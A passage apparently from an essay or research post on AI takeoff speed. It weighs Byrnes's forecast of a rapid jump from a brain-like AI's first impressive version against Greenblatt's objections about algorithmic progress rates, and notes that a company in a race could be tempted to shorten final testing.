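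The rest would have to come from better algorithms, and past rates suggest that this would take years. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at Byrnes's rate of 30 percent a year, and nearly seven at Epoch's rate. AI researchers working in large numbers could go much faster, but the two-year limit would be hard to meet from such a poor starting point. Byrnes's forecast therefore depends on the first impressive version already being close to the best possible one. He expects this because he thinks the cortex is simple, and because researchers who got stuck could consult a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers. Greenblatt replies that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and still took many years of research.

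People could also slow the jump on purpose. Byrnes thinks this would add months at best, and only if one group was far ahead, kept its algorithm secret and spent its lead on testing. In the table above, the final tests take up almost a third of the fastest schedule, so a company in a race would be tempted to shorten them first.
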